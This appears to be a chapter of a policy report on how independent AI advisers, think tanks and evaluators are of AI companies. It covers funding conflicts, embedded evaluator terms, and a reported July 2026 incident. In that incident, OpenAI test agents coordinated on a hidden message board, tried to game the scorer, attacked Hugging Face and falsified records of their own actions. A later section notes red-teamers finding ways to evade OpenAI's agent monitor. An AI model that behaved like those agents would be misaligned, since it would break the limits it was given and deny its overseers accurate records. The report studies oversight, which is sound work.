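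Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, suspected that AI companies had gained from RAND's help with President Biden's executive order on AI. In a letter of 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he gave RAND's president, Jason Matheny, two weeks to explain RAND's role. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in Senate testimony six weeks before Biden signed it. That suggests RAND had influence, but not that a company controlled RAND. Alstott had made his recommendations in public, where anyone could object to them.

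Cruz's evidence about the companies was mixed. He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. This was out of date, as Anthropic says Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was a member while the White House was drafting the order, when his membership mattered most. Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and had been on OpenAI's board. She is an odd choice as evidence that RAND served OpenAI, because she had voted to dismiss its chief executive.

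He also described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It did give RAND a lot, and Cruz put the total for 2023 at $16 million. The terms of the gifts are also relevant:

- Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend $10.5 million. He divided it between a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and a research fund.
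- In announcing another gift, of $2.5 million, Open Philanthropy praised Matheny's earlier work at CSET, in the White House and at an intelligence research agency.
- After July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

A donor who lets the recipient choose the projects has little control over any one study. The donor mainly decides whom to trust with the money, and a recipient who wants another gift has a reason to keep that trust.

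The order would have been an odd way to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, because its reporting duty would have fallen on large developers and spared most of their smaller rivals. Cruz wrote that it would let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". In fact, the duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which almost no company could afford. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

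By the four tests, RAND's weakest point was its president's position at Anthropic. RAND's money came from an investor in Anthropic, which is a real but less direct conflict, and Cruz offered no evidence that any company supplied text or could block what RAND wrote. Part of his complaint doesn't depend on the companies. A wealthy couple with strong views about the dangers of AI paid for research at an institute that then helped write President Biden's order, and voters may reasonably object to that even if the couple made no money from AI. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

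### A donor with shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In the same period, his foundation funded much of the outside research on AI policy. It gave CSET alone $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding.

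In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by that year, and was worth billions when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

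The transfer solved only part of the problem. The couple gave up their personal gain about four years after investing, so Moskovitz stood to profit from Anthropic's success for most of the period that Cruz complained about. A non-profit now holds the stake and will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, but the couple's spokesman declined to name it. If that non-profit funds AI policy research, the researchers' budgets may depend on the share price of a company they study.

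On the other hand, Moskovitz has called for a slowdown that would probably make the stake less valuable. On the day of the listing, he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

Coefficient's next donors may be a bigger problem for its independence than its first donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That is true so far, because Moskovitz and Tuna contributed most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given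 away.

TNW argues that scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their share prices, so if the shares fall, there will be less money for checking AI systems just when checks are most needed. Funding pledged in shares does depend on their price. Anthropic's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion nine days later, and pledges made in its shares would have shrunk by the same proportion. But a fall in price makes scrutiny more urgent only in some cases, such as after a serious accident. Shares can also fall because customers are buying less AI, and then there may be less to worry about.

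A think tank that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares could lose more independence when the share price rises than when it falls. Suppose it is deciding whether to recommend a pause in training large models. If Congress took the advice, the think tank's income would probably drop, so it would have a financial reason not to recommend the pause, even if nobody at Anthropic threatened it. Donors could remove much of this conflict by selling their shares early and giving the cash, ideally enough for several years at a time.

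### Think tanks that take money from technology companies

The public can't add up what AI companies give to think tanks. Charities report their large donors to the IRS, but the public version usually leaves out the names. Some think tanks voluntarily publish donor lists, often with broad ranges instead of exact amounts. Brookings has disclosed in notes under articles on technology that companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft give it general, unrestricted support.

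Brookings therefore does poorly on financial independence, yet at a September 2025 hearing its witness, Nicol Turner Lee, opposed the pause on state AI laws that the industry's witness requested. One witness can't prove that an institution is free of influence, but ignoring everyone with corporate funding would have meant ignoring the person who argued most directly against the industry's position at that hearing.

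The best-known case on the other side dates from June 2017, when Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the New America think tank, published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google. Google and the family foundation of its then executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. The New York Times reported that August that New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, had told Lynn within days of the statement that his team would have to leave. Slaughter said the reason was how Lynn treated colleagues, and both she and Google denied that the company had forced him out.

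Even if they were right, the affair shows how money can affect what gets published without a contract giving donors that power. Managers know who their large donors are, and may worry about a critical statement before any donor contacts them. Lynn could still publish, and his team continued as a separate organisation, but few researchers can take a whole team with them when they leave.

Some of the largest current gifts go to non-profits in general. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside non-profits, according to TNW, which is about 50 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Most of the host organizations will probably have nothing to do with AI policy. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake that would have been worth about $75 billion at the listing. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this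 year. A small fraction of this money could change AI policy work, where a grant of a few million dollars can pay for a whole team.

Companies can also form ties with think tanks without funding them. In June 2025 Anthropic appointed Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, to the trust that Matheny had left. Members of the trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a list of donors would not reveal the connection. The House's disclosure form might, but only if Fontaine testified, and a colleague could testify about Anthropic without mentioning Fontaine's role.

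### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner was a researcher at CSET and a member of OpenAI's board when she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. The paper examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. One way is to make a sacrifice. The paper credits Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude to avoid speeding up the race between companies, and says that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry.

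The New York Times reported the following month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised a rival while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board.

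In 2024 Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her over the paper, but that they had already been discussing his dismissal. A law firm's review for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, so on either account the paper alone did not cause it.

As a director, Toner was far from independent of OpenAI. She had legal duties to the organisation and saw confidential information that she couldn't publish. Her paper criticised the company anyway, and OpenAI could not stop CSET from publishing it. Altman's reaction shows why such papers are rare. Someone who values a board seat has a strong reason to leave out criticism of the company, and readers wouldn't know it was missing.

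The paper had a second conflict, which drew much less attention. CSET had relied almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, whose main donor still owned part of Anthropic, the company that came out better in the comparison. Nobody has produced evidence that this affected the text, and Toner's co-authors had no seat at either company. Still, taken alone, each conflict would have led a suspicious reader to expect a different bias, the first toward OpenAI and the second toward Anthropic.

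### Witnesses who used to work at a developer

Former employees are useful to a committee because they know things that other outsiders don't. Toner and a former OpenAI engineer, William Saunders, both testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The companies no longer pay such witnesses, but some still own shares, which the House's form does not require them to disclose. Many have also signed confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, since a developer may release several new models in the year after they leave.

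Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, looks very independent of his old employer. He left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). But Goertzel objects to how the media told the story. He says Coxon already belonged to a network of people who feared AI before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this network helped him publicise his exit.

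If that is right, it affects the value of Coxon's resignation as evidence more than it affects his independence. A researcher who arrived calm and left frightened has probably seen something alarming. One who was frightened all along may have seen it too, but his resignation alone is weaker evidence of it. A committee should therefore ask Coxon what he observed and give less weight to the fact that he quit. It should also ask about Goertzel's interests, since he runs an AI company.

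### What 17 interviews can tell us about capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve an industry instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 about whether this was happening to American AI policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to academics, think-tank researchers and grant-makers. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

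For each interview they counted which channels of influence the expert considered important.

| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Persuading officials that rules would help China win a race | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists' meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for university research or supplying its computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about a model's training data | 9 |
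| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |

Much of what the experts described was legal and fairly ordinary. A company publishes its own safety policy, and officials then treat it as the starting point for a law, or the company moves the argument to technical details, where it has better data. The former staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, and said "it feels like you're just losing".

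Three of the experts noted that the academic examples apply to think tanks too. According to the former staffer, companies can find and support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, which is easier than paying someone to change their mind. A researcher supported this way can truthfully say that no donor has ever influenced a word they wrote. But the donor affects who gets to be a researcher at all, and none of the four tests detects that very well when applied to one person at a time.

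Interviews of this kind can establish that a channel exists, especially when several people describe the same episode. They can also show how it works from the inside, which public records seldom do. They can't show how common it is or how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly through personal referrals, so 15 out of 17 does not mean that 88% of experts would agree. They also showed each interviewee a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have made people more likely to mention "agenda-setting" than they would have been unprompted.

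Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One economist said that such barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Cruz's theory about the executive order therefore had little support among these experts, a year after Biden's aides began asking companies for promises.

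Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, but the public interest is hard to define. The experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI rules, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Someone who cares mainly about innovation could therefore call a strict law captured, while someone who cares mainly about safety could say the same of a lenient one.

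The study is itself a good case on which to try the four tests. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, and the work came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, funded by "gifts from RAND supporters" whom the paper does not name. Open Philanthropy was a large supporter of RAND and later gave money for that centre. Wei and colleagues looked only at influence by companies and left out other interest groups. That limit is sensible for a short study, but it means they did not examine the kind of influence RAND's critics complain about most.

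### Is the AI safety movement too close to the industry?

Many of the think tanks and evaluators in this field belong to a loose movement of people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2026, critics attacked the movement for its ties to AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to these companies and are too willing to hand the future to AI. From the right, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) charges that Anthropic's allies are backing organisations that warn the public about AI.

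Williams thinks the ties make the movement too weak to restrain the companies, whereas Crozier suspects that the movement's warnings serve a company's interests. A third accusation, simpler and more cynical, is that the companies' own warnings are a trick to raise their share prices, distract people from present harms, or obtain rules that only large companies can meet.

Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, responds to the cynical claim that worry about AI is a plot by the companies. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid. He wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Kokotajlo and others, so he is not neutral, but most of his evidence is public and easy to check.

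Alexander's best evidence that outsiders worry too is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or some similarly severe and permanent loss of control, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share could be lower, but it would have to be far lower before anyone could say that only the companies were worried. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is a slip, since he has just explained that Hinton left a job at Google to speak out. Hinton belongs with former insiders such as Kokotajlo and Coxon.

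Alexander's argument about timing is hard to rebut, because Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, can't have invented his fears about AI to sell a product he didn't yet have. He took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that competition between companies could turn into an arms race.

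The argument that a plot would be stupid is weaker. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still gave the company more than $80 billion. Companies can apparently raise money while sounding alarmed, though this doesn't show that Anthropic issued the warnings for profit.

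Sincere warnings can also come with self-interested advice. When the companies raised the alarm in September 2026, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), and noted in the headline that they were also seeking to shape how AI is controlled. A chief executive who has feared AI since 2013 may still prefer rules that his own company already follows, so Alexander's evidence about what people believed in 2013 does not show which law they would like today. One expert in the capture study said that a company's sincere support for regulation can be "co-opted" by others with more selfish aims.

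Alexander's argument therefore doesn't refute Williams's charge, which never depended on anyone lying. The ties are documented. Anthropic drew most of its early staff from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and Moskovitz was an investor. People have moved from the movement's largest funder to Anthropic, and far more money may soon flow the other way.

The evidence from this autumn mostly suggests that those ties have not made the movement obedient, since people who depended on Anthropic's goodwill would be unlikely to criticize it as openly as some did. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company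 to get everyone killed".

But the people who speak most freely may be those with the least to lose, such as a researcher who has already resigned. Williams's claim would be better tested on organisations that expect some of the new money and have staff to pay. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so most of those gifts have not yet arrived. Crozier's charge that independent groups do Anthropic's work is already hard to reconcile with what some of them demand, since a ban on AI that builds better AI would hurt Anthropic as much as any competitor.

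## What outsiders can learn about the companies' systems

Advisers with no ties to an AI company usually have no inside knowledge of it. They can test the models it sells, read what it publishes, and learn more from state filings, journalists and former staff. Outsiders learn least from these sources about unreleased models and how companies use AI internally. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a model that has never been available to the public, so the break-in is a good test of what outsiders can miss when they rely on each source.

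### Released models and safety reports

Anyone can pay to use a released model and publish what they find. Researchers don't need the company's approval to measure how long a task the model can finish or how often it makes things up. But they are testing a finished product, with filters that the company can switch off for its own staff. For the July test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests. It had also never planned to release the main model involved, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes as an internal research prototype, so no test of OpenAI's products could have covered that model.

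Developers also publish reports on the risks of their models, including unreleased models, and they decide what to include. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

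Such access can change the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reader of the public report could have suspected this, but with much less evidence. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

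### Incident reports, leaks and former staff

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's definition of an incident depends largely on death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and agents can break into another company without causing any of these. When the law does require a report, the developer sends it to the state's emergency services office. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request and will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. At a Senate hearing in September, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents occur, because companies may never disclose many of them.

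Leaks can expose what a company would not publish. In May 2024 Vox obtained the contract terms that OpenAI had used to keep departing staff from criticising it, and the company soon backed down. A leaked test result is harder to interpret than a contract, because the leaker chooses what to show and outsiders can't run the test again. News reports about unreleased models are also hard to check. In July 2026 KQED repeated a Bloomberg report that three OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, but investigators with access to the records later attributed all or nearly all of the activity to two models.

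Former staff can explain how a company makes decisions, which documents rarely do. Daniel Kokotajlo told senators on 30 September that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). But he left two years before the break-in, so when he told them the swarm numbered about a thousand, he was probably relying on the same published reports as everyone else.

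### Letters, subpoenas and lawsuits

Members of Congress can ask companies for information directly. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He complained that OpenAI's own report had "redacted many important details", quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also asked what restrictions OpenAI had placed on independent investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

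A company can refuse a request like this. Hawley also invited Sam Altman to the hearing on 30 September, and Altman declined, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Only a subpoena could force a company to give Congress records about an unreleased model, but the committee has to know what to demand, and lawyers can argue for months over the subpoena's scope. The committee may also never publish the records it receives.

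Outsiders can also get the same records through a court case, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If a judge agrees and dismisses the case early, the group may never see any documents.

### Ways into a company

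The other way to learn about unreleased models is to get the company's permission. Employees see the most but usually can't publish what they see. The main options for an outsider who wants to publish are to test a model before its release or to work inside the company as an evaluator.

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. The groups that tested GPT-5 examined, among other things, whether it would deceive people and how well it could hack. A company can pay for such tests as it would pay a consultant, though METR, one of the testers, refuses payment. Testers usually get limited time with a nearly finished model.

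This kind of testing was unlikely to catch the July incident. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the less important of the two models involved. According to OpenAI, that was also the day one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal server that agents later used to communicate. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough, because models can be dangerous while still inside the company.

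METR has also examined unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes to itself while working out what to do. That was much better access than a customer gets. But the assessment period ended on 16 March, and OpenAI's researchers later said that their agents had been improvising message boards since at least May. An assessment can't detect behavior that appears after it ends, so there is a good case for having evaluators stay on.

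Accenture, a large consulting firm, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and will test new models and their safeguards from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said the money should come from a shared fund or the government, neither of which is available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

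The size of the payments probably matters less than the business relationship. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive $200 million a year, well under 1% of its revenue. But Accenture sells its clients help with AI, and a harsh report on Claude would reflect badly on a product it has adopted itself. A small non-profit could have less reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if it had less money.

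### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), this includes company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

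| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI, if the information is confidential |
| Who may block or delay | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may request a delay |
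| Who pays | METR refuses payment as a matter of policy | The same for METR; the other three follow their own policies |
| Who can end the deal | No statute requires Anthropic to continue | No statute requires OpenAI to continue |

Anthropic's terms look better for an evaluator who doesn't yet know where the problem is. METR's staff can follow up on something odd they hear from an engineer, while an assessor at OpenAI who found something outside the agreed scope might have to negotiate before pursuing it. But a narrow scope is easier to finish, and four organisations with different methods may notice more than one would. Anthropic has other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

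The redaction clauses differ in how much they let a company withhold. Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified, without revealing the contents. A clause that covers "confidential" information is much broader, since a company can call almost anything it hasn't published confidential. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

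Anthropic's narrower rule did not apply to everything METR published that autumn. In its review of 5 November, METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, presumably because the two had agreed on the terms of that review earlier. METR could still report whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

Neither company pays METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR still depends on them for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic Gyges argued that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to such employees, ties that would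 probably require an accountant to turn down an audit.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism. An evaluator whose report the company can't veto has some power, even without authority to give orders. But the company can still revoke the evaluator's access, as Gyges pointed out. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, although a bank can't remove its examiners. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will make it harder for a company to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, though it could still replace one evaluator with a friendlier one.

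### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best account of the July incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by three outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access. They explain that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. These agents discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal server, and on 8 July one of them started what became the main message board.

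About 1,200 agents used that board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that would score the test. By 11 July, roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

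OpenAI did not have to admit investigators or publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out. On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra started that evening. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the first batch of records was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

By the end, the outsiders had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, as well as the contents of the main message board. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. They also could not search the company's systems, so they had to ask OpenAI for data and wait for it.

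This left a risk that OpenAI would hand over only the less embarrassing records. To check, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This simple test makes their count of agents much more credible than a promise from OpenAI would.

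The terms were tighter than those either company announced in the autumn. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They also agreed to leave out several subjects:

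- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could tell readers whether the public version left out anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it did not, except where they had marked an omission.

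METR took no payment for this work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. Few think tanks could have afforded that much computing for six days' work. The investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents because a single transcript could run to millions of words. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the humans didn't notice for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had sometimes lied.

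OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but they admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. This seems a more serious limit on their independence than the free credits. METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that concern.

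### What senators learned and what they had to trust

Congress knew about the incident before METR published anything. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI to ask about its safeguards. A later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, summarised what the two companies had disclosed. According to the letter, an "AI agent" had used two models, one of them secret, to search for the answers to a test, and the intrusion seemed to have begun days before OpenAI noticed.

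That summary left out most of what later alarmed people. Hundreds of agents had coordinated, and METR's team concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program and had little interest in stealing the answers. Many had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and the team found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI had revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, so METR was not the only possible source for that. But the company could not have given Congress an account by people who had read the records and did not work for it.

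Chris Painter, METR's president, told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 1,200 had joined the message board and that about 700 had eventually taken part in the break-in (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The last two figures had been public for five weeks in a 91-page report. His testimony presented them to senators who may not have read the report and who could ask him what the figures meant.

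The senators still had to trust OpenAI on several points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. It also said that 26 June was the first time a model had gained administrator access to the server, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. The biggest gap is that the investigators saw no transcripts from the attack of 13 to 19 July, after their cut-off date, in which agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. They thought it unlikely that agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but agents may have had the access to do so by then.

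The senators could at least tell what was missing, because METR's investigators had listed the subjects they did not cover. A committee could use that list to decide which records to demand. The day before the hearing, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), called on the government to look for systemic failures, a question METR's investigation had left out.

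METR filled one of the gaps itself. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how one of its researchers and a colleague from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that stage for its most capable models. In September, senators had no independent findings on OpenAI's monitoring, although it bears directly on whether such an incident could happen again.

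One of Painter's figures is also hard to reconcile with his own organisation's report. He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, while the report gives "tens of thousands". The difference affects how common the behaviour was, since 7% of the agents joined the attack if OpenAI launched 10,000, but only about 2% did if it launched 30,000. Painter may have been counting a smaller set of tests, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has the launch records.

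Cotra, one of the three investigators, wants the public to have to take much less on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. AI evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, whereas financial auditors can check a company's accounts against agreed rules. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge that judgement or develop better rules. Some evidence probably has to stay secret, such as details that would help an attacker, but there is little reason to withhold the number of agents that OpenAI launched in July.

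## How an outside proposal becomes policy

Almost every claim that an outsider changed a law is open to doubt. If Congress one day requires AI companies to publish the evidence that Ajeya Cotra wants released, her essay may have contributed, or senators may have acted without reading it because the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed them.

### What counts as influence

The influence of advice is the difference between what happened to a policy and what would have happened without the advice. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing and a think tank's report raises that to 40%. The report's influence is ten percentage points, even if the bill fails. If the chance was already 95%, the bill would very likely have passed without the report, even if it copied whole paragraphs from it. Advice can also change a bill's content without affecting whether it passes, and sometimes advice backfires.

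Nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice, so people usually look for matching text in the resulting policy. But two people who face the same problem often propose the same solution, or both take it from a third person. An adviser who talks to officials regularly may also recommend what they already plan to do. Senator Ted Cruz noticed that President Biden's AI order contained all six of a RAND official's recommendations. If the RAND official recommended what the administration already planned, that would explain the match about as well as Cruz's explanation that the advice influenced the order.

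Citations are also weak evidence of influence, because an official can make a decision first and find a study to support it afterwards. The most useful advice may also be given in a phone call that nobody cites. Asking the people involved doesn't solve the problem, because think tanks need successes to show their donors and politicians like to present ideas as their own.

### Following a proposal step by step

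Political scientists often use process tracing, which means working out what each explanation predicts at every stage of a decision and then checking the record. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) separates evidence that must exist if an explanation is true from evidence that nearly proves it. For example, advice can't have shaped a bill unless it reached somebody involved before they settled the text, but plenty of advice that had no effect also passes that test. An email in which an aide pastes a think tank's paragraph into a draft would nearly prove where the words came from, but not finding one would prove little, since most such emails stay private.

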